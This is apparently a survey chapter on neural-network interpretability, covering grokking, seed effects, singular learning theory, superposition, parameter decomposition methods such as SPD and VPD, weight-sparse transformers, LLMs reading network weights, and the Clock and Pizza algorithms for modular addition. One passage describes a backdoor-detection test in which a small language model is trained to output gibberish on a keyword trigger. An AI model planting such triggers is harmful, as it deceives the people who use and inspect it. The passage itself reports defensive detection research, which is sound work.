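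Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how the weight norm affects when networks generalise. When small networks trained normally on modular addition, they generalised once the norm had fallen to a certain value, which varied by only 1–2% across different amounts of data. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at levels up to 15% above or below this value. The networks generalised at every level, and the waiting time roughly doubled for each 10% increase in the norm. The norm therefore affected when these networks generalised, but they did not have to reach a particular value. The effect changed in networks that normalise their activations, and it carried over only partly to parity.

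### The training data

The content of the training data matters as well as the amount. In the grammar task from the previous section, every training question fits both the linear and the hierarchical rule. *Sometimes I am a tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied the syntactic complexity of the training sentences. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the composition of the data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. *Position* also cites the work as a warning that a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another whose training data differed slightly.

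Training examples can therefore favour one rule without contradicting the other. Circuit efficiency may be the reason here too, if a shortcut becomes less efficient as sentences become more varied. This is a guess, and circuit efficiency is hard to apply to language. Varma and colleagues say their account relies on two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas a realistic model has many groups, each contributing something different to the task.

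The order in which data arrive can also affect which rule a network learns. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw code names for the cities but never their coordinates, so they could learn the map only from these relations. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from outside them. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct.

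In one version of the experiment, no statement in the initial training (pretraining) related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models learned a separate map for each group, and none of 30 fine-tuned runs scored above 20% on the mixed questions. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%. All 25 runs that added statements linking the groups only after pretraining also scored below 20%. Some models did much better when pretraining included such statements from the start.

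### The random seed

Only some did, though. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models on the linked data, changing only the seed. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after fine-tuning their scores on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park count 216 of them as failures. Most of these still did well on held-out questions about a single group, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

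Fine-tuning also has a random seed, so Yang and Park tested whether it or the pretraining seed mattered more. They fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. In a second experiment, with seven models fine-tuned fourteen times each, it accounted for 90%, but that figure is inflated because they chose the seven models to range from the best to the worst.

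Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained a model with every combination of their initial weights and data orders, to separate the effects of the two. A seed's original score was almost uncorrelated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) and with how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 36%, while the two seeds it combined had scored 30% and 25%. So neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explains a good result. However, they pretrained each combination only once, so the experiment is better evidence that the two interact than of how strongly they do.

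Yang and Park also looked for what the good models had that the others lacked. They trained two poor models to match a good model's activations at the fifth of their six layers, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Their scores rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training the poor models to match the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%, even though their outputs on the original tasks now agreed with it more closely. The good model's advantage was therefore in its internal representation of the cities, and training on its outputs did not transfer that advantage. The experiment does not show which property of the representation matters. Matching activations also helped in Pythia, a family of public language models, on questions that require combining two learned facts, but only at deep layers.

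### How much room each solution has

We can also compare solutions by how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this with the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights around a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. (In some cases there is an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.) A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution has more room around it.

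For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal weights form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. In the original two-weight model, the loss is (a + b − 1)² when every input is 1. The near-optimal weights form a strip along the line a + b = 1, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. The strip shrinks more slowly because moving along the line doesn't change the loss.

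An ideal Bayesian learner's preference between regions of weights depends directly on the learning coefficient, λ. Such a learner assigns probability to all possible weights and favours those that fit the data. After n examples, the probability it gives a region with minimum loss L is roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). If two regions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by ½, then after 10,000 examples the learner favours the region with the smaller coefficient by about 100 to 1.

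The same theory also provides a way to study a network's parts. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, consider random changes to a trained model's weights, where changes that raise the overall loss are exponentially less likely. They use these to define a susceptibility for each component C of the model and each next word (or piece of a word) in a text:

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss from changing C, loss on this word − average loss)

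Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A negative susceptibility therefore means that changes to C that harm the model overall also tend to harm this prediction, which suggests that C supports the prediction. A positive susceptibility suggests that C works against the prediction.

Wang and colleagues' model had about three million weights and 16 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Each word in its context therefore had 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, which they plotted in two dimensions at several points in training. Kinds of text that started out mixed together, such as numbers, brackets and the beginnings of words, gradually separated. Repeated phrases became distinct as the model formed its induction circuit, which predicts that a phrase will continue as it did earlier in the text. The plots also showed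 a separate group for spaces and line breaks that nobody had noticed before.

The plots were similar across four seeds. This is compatible with the large differences between Yang and Park's seeds, because models can divide up kinds of text in the same way and still follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs. The plots also lose detail and distort distances because they flatten 16 dimensions into two. Susceptibilities suggest which parts of a model support a prediction, but they do not show what those parts calculate.

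### Volume or the optimiser

Researchers disagree about whether the volume of weight space a solution occupies explains which solution training finds. On one view, random starts and noisy updates make training more likely to end in larger regions, much as a Bayesian learner would favour them. Memorising many unrelated answers constrains the weights so much that few settings will do it, so training would favour general rules even if gradient descent were not itself biased towards them.

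The opposing view is that the optimiser selects the rule, because gradient descent follows a particular path and may never reach the roomiest region. In the two-weight model, every point on the line a + b = 1 has the same amount of room around it, so volume cannot explain why a run ends at one point rather than another, but the starting weights and the update formula explain this completely. Song and Ye's small models also show that how quickly training reaches a solution can matter.

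Many results fit both views. Notsawo and colleagues found that adding layers to a linear network can lead it to a solution with few non-zero weights, without any penalty. Suppose an extra layer replaces a weight a with a product u·v. If a can be anywhere between 0 and 1, values below 0.01 take up 1% of the range. If u and v can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, pairs with a product below 0.01 take up 5.6% of the square, so small values make up a larger share of the possible settings. Gradient descent also favours few non-zero weights, because it changes u at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to u, so a product that starts near zero grows slowly while others grow faster.

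In a very small network, we could draw weights at random, keep the ones that fit the training data, and count how many follow each rule. If trained networks followed the rules in different proportions from this random sample, the volume of weight space each rule occupies could not be the whole explanation. Even if the proportions matched, volume would predict only how often each rule appears across many training runs, not which rule a particular network has learned.

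### Training history as evidence

If training conditions influence which rule a network learns, a record of training is evidence about that rule. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as how the finished model produces it, because an account of training can apply to every model the process produces. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and see the main obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information.

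Grokking is a favourable case for this approach. Someone who knows the critical data size can predict that a network will return to memorising if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction, but they already knew the two competing solutions. It is also harder to infer the steps a network uses from its training history than to infer its general method. Varma and colleagues suspect that many different circuits carry out the same general method, and that the initial weights determine which one training finds.

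Two changes can happen together during training without one causing the other. Truong and colleagues saw wave-like patterns develop in their networks' weights, as the trigonometric method would require, while the norm was falling. But they did not intervene on the circuits, and they claim only a correlation. An overall loss curve can also be smooth while particular skills improve suddenly. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) in which such improvements were visible only when the researchers measured the loss separately for different types of example.

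Yang and Park tested all 278 of their models on the original tasks at 42 points during pretraining, but the results never separated the models that would later generalise well from those that would not. Of the 27 models with the lowest final loss, only two were among the 15 that scored at least 30% after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Yang and Park also measured how well a simple linear formula could extract the correct angle from each model's activations. This measure was more informative, but the 27 models that did best on it still included only seven of the 15.

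## Why the weights do not show the algorithm, and attempts to take them apart

A learned algorithm is hard to read from a network's weights partly because there are so many of them. Another, fairly minor reason is that many different sets of weights carry out exactly the same calculation. A more important reason is that trained networks store several things in the same units and spread single calculations over many units.

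### Reordered and rescaled units

The sum network for XOR computes ReLU(x+y) − 2·ReLU(x+y−1). Swap its two hidden units. Then take the unit that computes ReLU(x+y−1), multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The result is

−0.2·ReLU(10x+10y−10) + ReLU(x+y)

The output is the same for every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). At (1,1), for example, the rescaled unit has an activation of 10 instead of 1, and it contributes −0.2 × 10 = −2, as before. Any positive number would work in place of 10, so there are infinitely many rescaled versions. A layer of 64 units also has 64! equivalent orderings, or about 10⁸⁹.

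These symmetries make it hard to compare networks by their weights. In the example, the sum of the squared weights rises from 10 to about 303, although the function has not changed. Subtracting one list of weights from the other would give large differences that mean nothing. Weight decay reduces the problem a little, since it favours the rescaled versions with the smallest sum of squares, but it treats all orderings alike.

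The same algebra works on every equivalent version of a network, so symmetries do not hide the algorithm from someone studying a single version. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, only the weights of two small networks. The networks used the function tanh instead of ReLU. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the output unchanged. A network with eight such units has 8! × 2⁸, or about ten million, equivalent versions. When Liu and Yang reordered the units and flipped the signs for half of them, Astra described the same relationships as before and gave them almost the same strengths (2.44 against 2.35 in one network, 1.71 against 1.72 in the other).

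### Superposition and spread-out computation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Networks often store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. A list of units is then not a list of features, whereas it would be in the simplest arrangement, where each feature has its own unit.

Suppose a layer has to represent three features, A, B and C, with only two units, which pass on their sums without applying ReLU. It can represent A as the activations (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions at equal angles in a plane. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number for that feature, adds the products and applies ReLU.

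| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present at a time, and it gets worse when features occur together. A network whose features rarely coincide can therefore store many more of them than it has units. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because neither unit represents a single feature. Unit 1 takes part in all three features, and a value of −0.5 could mean either B or C.

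Networks also spread single calculations over many units. A report by the German technology magazine t3n, *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, attributes this to the usual design, in which most units connect to every unit in the neighbouring layers, so even simple concepts are divided among distant parts of the model. A sum network with twenty copies of ReLU(x+y−1), each with an outgoing weight of −0.1, would give the same outputs as before. Removing one copy changes the answer at (1,1) only from 0 to 0.1, so someone who tested the units one by one might conclude that none of the twenty has much effect.

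Testing one unit at a time can also make useless parts look vital. If we add two units to the network that both compute ReLU(x), with outgoing weights of 5 and −5, their contributions always cancel. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one changes the output at x = 1 by 5. Redundancy in real networks makes such tests even less reliable. To find the algorithm, researchers need a way to divide the network into parts without assuming that those parts are the individual units.

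### Fractured entangled representations

Such a division may not be tidy. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, question the assumption that a network that performs better must also have better internal representations. They propose that gradient descent tends to produce fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means that the network repeats the same processing of one underlying piece of information in several disconnected places. "Entangled" means that these fragments also influence behaviours that should be independent.

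For example, a network that draws a face could calculate the shape of an eye once and use it for both sides, or calculate each eye separately. The two networks could draw exactly the same face, but changing the eye calculation in the first would alter both eyes, while changing one of the two calculations in the second would leave the eyes mismatched. Kumar and colleagues base their hypothesis partly on networks like these, which produce the same output but differ inside, and partly on older observations from neuroevolution, where networks develop through mutation and selection.

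*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates this to symmetry. Networks with the same outputs form one large class, which divides into smaller classes of networks that also respond the same way to interventions. A fractured network and a tidy one can belong to the same large class but not the same smaller one. For example, the two XOR networks agree on all four training inputs but respond differently to ablation.

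The hypothesis is plausible but may not hold for trained networks in general. Whether a representation looks entangled depends on how we divide it into parts. In the table above, the units are entangled but the three directions are perfectly separate, so inspecting the network unit by unit would make it look more disordered than it is. Gradient descent can also replace fragmented representations with more unified ones, as it does in grokking. And a pair of networks with the same output, one tidy and one untidy, proves that both kinds of solution exist, but not how often training on large and varied data produces the untidy kind.

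### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition avoids the choice between units by writing the network's weights as a sum of components. It looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few components to process any given input. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), published in early 2025, was the first method of this kind. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. The researcher had to guess in advance how many components each input would need, and the method estimated each component's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to what a part does.

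Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method they call SPD. A network stores the weights between two layers as a matrix W, a grid of numbers with one row for each receiving unit. SPD approximates each matrix by a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C·V_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. The difference network's first matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), needs only one subcomponent, which computes x − y, adds it to the first hidden unit and subtracts it from the second. SPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can in principle separate calculations that are in superposition.

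Training adjusts the subcomponents to reduce four losses. The first, which Bushnaq and colleagues call faithfulness, requires them to add up to the original weights. If N is the number of weights in the network, it is

L_faith = (1/N) · Σ (W − Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ)²

where the outer sum covers every weight. Here "faithfulness" refers only to matching the weights, not to matching the network's behaviour or steps.

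The next two losses check which subcomponents an input x needs. For each subcomponent c, a small additional network predicts a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 (unnecessary) and 1 (essential). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x))·r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unnecessary one can have any strength from zero to full. The reconstruction loss, L_recon, measures how much the output changes as a result. A second version, L_layer, does this in one layer at a time, because changing all the layers at once gives a noisy signal.

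Testing partial removal matters because complete removal can be misleading. If we remove the sum network's entire first matrix and give it the input (1,1), both hidden units become zero and the output is 0, which happens to be right. If we halve the matrix instead, the output is ReLU(1) − 2·ReLU(0) = 1, which is wrong. Only the second test shows that the network needs these weights on this input.

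The method could still reconstruct every output perfectly by calling every subcomponent essential. The fourth loss, L_min = Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p, prevents this by penalising high importance (p is a positive number that the researcher chooses). The total loss is

L_SPD = L_faith + β₁·L_recon + β₂·L_layer + β₃·L_min

where the β values set how much each part counts.

### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

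Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. One held features in superposition, one performed more calculations than it had units, and others spread their representations across layers. They report that SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two that were impractical to decompose with APD. However, each subcomponent SPD finds belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers has to be assembled from several subcomponents. In these tests, the researchers already knew which ones belonged together.

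Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers. The model read a list of symbols that ended in a repeat of an earlier one, and had to output the symbol that had followed it the first time. To do this, it must first record at each symbol which one came before it, then use those records to find the symbol that came after the earlier copy of the final one. SPD found this circuit, using one subcomponent in each of five matrices and eleven in a sixth, which had to carry the identity of any of 128 symbols. When Christensen and Smith withheld information about position from the first step, attention to the preceding symbol fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as would be expected if the model works in these two steps.

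The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost perfectly, but its attention pattern in the first layer matched less well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' attention patterns, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The mismatch may affect only positions that are irrelevant to the answer, but it could also mean that some of the decomposed model's steps differ from the original's.

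Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer sharply reduced the probability the model gave to the right sport and left other facts largely intact. They warn that decomposing a model with so little text leaves most subcomponents unused, and that training can then add new calculations to them, which may produce a neat circuit that the original model does not contain. They adjusted the losses to discourage this, but their evidence that it worked comes mostly from ablations.

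### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went on to decompose a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD. Random strengths rarely hit on the most damaging combination, so VPD also searches for it, using gradient steps that increase the reconstruction error. It also has a penalty on how often each subcomponent is needed:

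L_freq = average over inputs of Σ_c |g_c|^p · log₂(1 + F_c)

where F_c is the total of |g_c|^p over all the inputs in the batch. This encourages VPD to break a subcomponent with several jobs into more specialised ones.

VPD used 9,972 subcomponents, but on average only 205 of them, about 2%, were needed at any one position in a text. Many responded to recognisable kinds of text. Some in the attention layers worked across several heads, so examining one head at a time would have shown only fragments of them. For instance, one pair detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

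To see how much of the model these pieces explain, they compared the original model's loss with that of the decomposed versions. They also reported how far into training the original model had performed as well as the decomposed versions, as a percentage of its total training computation.

| Version | Loss on held-out text | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
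| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The selected subcomponents therefore reproduce the model about as well as an early version of it does, one trained for an eighth of the time or less. Language models learn common patterns first, so the subcomponents probably miss much of what makes the finished model better than its earlier versions.

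More worryingly, the search for damaging combinations showed that parts VPD classed as unnecessary could together wreck the output. After 20 search steps, the decomposed model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the two models' outputs had little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, since some combinations may have nothing to do with how the model works. That is reasonable, but nobody has established how robust a decomposition needs to be.

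To reach the same loss, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders, which replace a layer with a simpler approximation. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although VPD still performed better on objectives it had not been trained on.

### Whether the decomposition is unique

A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so requiring the parts to add up to the original weights does little to narrow the choice. SPD's other losses can also leave a choice, as the difference network shows. We can describe its first matrix with a single subcomponent that measures x − y and writes it to both hidden units with opposite signs, or with two subcomponents, one for each hidden unit. Both descriptions need exactly one subcomponent on (1,0) and (0,1), and none on (0,0) and (1,1). Both also reproduce the weights and outputs exactly, so their SPD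 losses are equal.

VPD's frequency penalty would break the tie in favour of one subcomponent per unit. The single subcomponent is needed on two of the four inputs, which gives a sum of 2 × log₂3 ≈ 3.2. With one subcomponent per unit, each is needed on only one input, which gives a lower sum of 2 × log₂2 = 2. But the description with the lower sum is not obviously truer. Saying that the network measures the difference between x and y and ignores the sign seems as good an account as saying that it checks separately whether x is larger and whether y is larger.

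The same ambiguity came up in the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents were involved in two unrelated calculations, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along the subcomponent's direction or against it. They say there are probably several ways to measure simplicity and they are not confident theirs is the best. They also point out that calling the components a network's true mechanisms assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models. A decomposition that passes all these tests is therefore good evidence that the network can be described that way, but weaker evidence that no other description would work as well.

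### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections and these are much easier to follow. For several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on general text. Performance on the task collapsed when they removed the circuit and kept everything else, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks.

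*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not the case in dense models. However, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so an explanation that holds for one kind of text may fail for another.

Training a sparse model this way makes it less capable. Gao estimated that the experimental model was at most about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018, though according to t3n nobody had compared the two directly. Explaining the sparse model also may not explain a dense one, because the two can learn different algorithms from the same text. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert one model's activations into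 the other's. The combined system could still predict text when some of its layers came from each model. This suggests that the two models represent similar information at matching layers, but they could still compute it in different ways.

### Reading weights as text

In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small game-playing network without running any code, and could also tell from a network's weights what the network had learned to do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated parts of this work over three days at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

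Networks that Astra wrote were very easy to read. Its network for the video game Breakout used only 815 of 20,486 possible weights. Goworek and colleagues gave these weights to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and asked each for an equivalent program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both models also worked out that the network follows the ball and ignores the bricks. They could do this because Astra had designed a set of rules and then turned them into weights.

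The results were more modest for networks that had learned by trial and error, which use nearly all of their weights. Without running any code, both models named the right game for all four of the MIT researchers' networks in each of three attempts, and did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. But much of the information was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board and a known type of object. Squares where an object never appears keep their small initial weights, so people can also see the layout in a simple picture of the weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games, Astra recovered where things were but mostly not how the games worked. For example, it identified Whac-A-Mole but not the rule that the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing.

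A reader can also fill in what the weights leave out with background knowledge. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. The model recognised one trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle pictures. Ahmed then changed the order of the network's outputs. Claude still found which outputs formed the vehicle group, but it named them according to the usual order and so took cars and trucks for deer and horses. On a network that classified satellite images, it correctly linked a "dark green" feature to one output but concluded that the output meant "frog", when it meant "trees". Most of these tests were run only once, and a model with no calculator could hardly trace 125,000 weights by hand, so the tests are better evidence of how a reading can go wrong than of what is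 impossible.

Liu and Yang trained networks of different sizes to predict deaths in simulated patients. They planted an extra relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high, and tested whether Astra could find it with and without running calculations. Using the weights alone, Astra found it in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three attempts. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculations gave it only the network's predictions and not its weights.

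That last result concerns the rule the network has learned, not the steps the network uses to compute it. A planted relationship affects the predictions, so someone who can query the network freely can find it without examining the weights.

Following a network's calculation from its weights seems to require breaking it into explicit steps. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a three-billion-weight language model trained to read the weights of toy transformers. It predicted their outputs with 99.0% accuracy, but only when the calculation was divided into separate operations. The model could access the weights easily but could not combine many operations at once.

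Goworek and colleagues also tried a task closer to a safety inspection. They trained pairs of small language models, teaching one model in each pair to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, reading the weights as text, identified the altered model in all ten attempts when the harmful examples had been present throughout training. When they had come only at the end, it was right seven times out of ten, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the altered model would do.

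## Modular addition, a small task with several explanations

Modular addition, the task from the grokking experiments, has become a standard test case for working out a learned algorithm by hand. The task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by the modulus p, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. There are few enough input pairs that researchers can test a trained network on all of them, and the networks they have studied most closely get all or nearly all of them right. Researchers therefore agree that these networks compute modular addition, but disagree about the steps the networks use to do it.

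All the main accounts start by placing numbers on a circle, which suits the task because counting wraps around at p. The number a goes at the angle w·a, where w = 360° × k/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). With p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30° and the circle is a clock face. With k = 5, each step is 150°, so numbers that differ by 5 become neighbours.

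### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the questions modulo 113. They concluded that it adds numbers by adding angles, a method that later researchers named the Clock algorithm. It has three steps:

1. The embedding, a table of numbers that the network stores for each input symbol, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb at a few frequencies.
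2. The attention heads and the MLP layer (a layer of ReLU units like those in the XOR networks) combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc). The logit of c is a weighted sum of these values over the frequencies.

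For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with w = 30°, the angles are 240° and 180°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 gets a logit of cos(0°) = 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 get cos(30°) = 0.87.

With a larger modulus, the right answer scores barely higher than some wrong ones at any single frequency. Modulo 113 at frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn of 113. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding the scores from several frequencies leaves the right answer well above the others, because different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies.

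Nanda and colleagues began with signs of this structure in the weights. A Fourier transform splits any list of 113 numbers into a constant and waves at 56 frequencies. The embedding contained significant amounts of only six frequencies, and the later layers used only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights that turn the MLP layer's activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

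Ablations supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP layer's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### Progress measures

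Networks trained on this task grok, and Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to follow what happens between memorising and generalising. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while test accuracy stays flat and then jumps. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the waves at the five key frequencies, the ones the finished algorithm uses. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

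For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit for general addition was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The sudden drop in test loss came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, after the circuit had formed, as the network lost its memorised answers.

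These measures require knowing the outcome, because researchers typically derive them from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, as Barez and colleagues note. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Excluded loss would rise in any network that came to depend on the same five frequencies, however it used them.

### The Pizza algorithm

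The Clock has to multiply one input's cosine by another's. ReLU units are not suited to this, but attention is, because it multiplies values from the input by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with constant attention weights to add modulo 59, and found that they learned a different method.

A Pizza network places a and b on the circle in the same way, then averages the two points. Their midpoint is

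cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the circle like slices of pizza. The MLP layer then doubles the midpoint's angle, which makes the two halves of each line equivalent. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units make an absolute value, as in the difference network for XOR. The resulting logit at one frequency is

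|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with w = 30°, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies 0.87 from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is the position of 2. Zhong and colleagues give an example of a simple version that uses absolute values. It gives about 63°, which is still closest to 2. Trained networks use more complicated combinations.

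The Clock's logit for the right answer is always 1 in the single-frequency formula, whereas the Pizza's depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Question (modulo 12) | Right answer | Clock: right answer | Clock: next number | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
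| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, 8 and 2 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 7 and 1 and 9 and 3 have the same midpoint but different answers. A Pizza therefore cannot work out 8 + 2 from this frequency, but a Clock still adds 240° and 60° to get 300°, the position of 10.

A Pizza network needs several frequencies for this reason as well. One network that Zhong and colleagues studied relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 26, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. When the researchers reduced the network's embedding to a single circle, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three circles 91.4%. A Clock network needed only three circles to answer every question correctly.

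### Telling a Clock from a Pizza

Zhong and colleagues used two tests to classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The responses should be the same if the network averages the two embeddings, but generally different if it multiplies them. The average similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. High similarity is almost automatic when attention is constant, because the network then receives little more than the sum of the embeddings. The test is more informative about networks that could have used either method.

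The second test, distance irrelevance, takes the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among questions with the same a − b, averages it over all values of a − b, and divides the result by the logits' standard deviation across all questions. A low value means the logits depend mostly on how far apart the inputs are, as in a Pizza. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

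To see what makes a network use one method or the other, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate α, which mixes ordinary and constant attention:

attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (constant attention)

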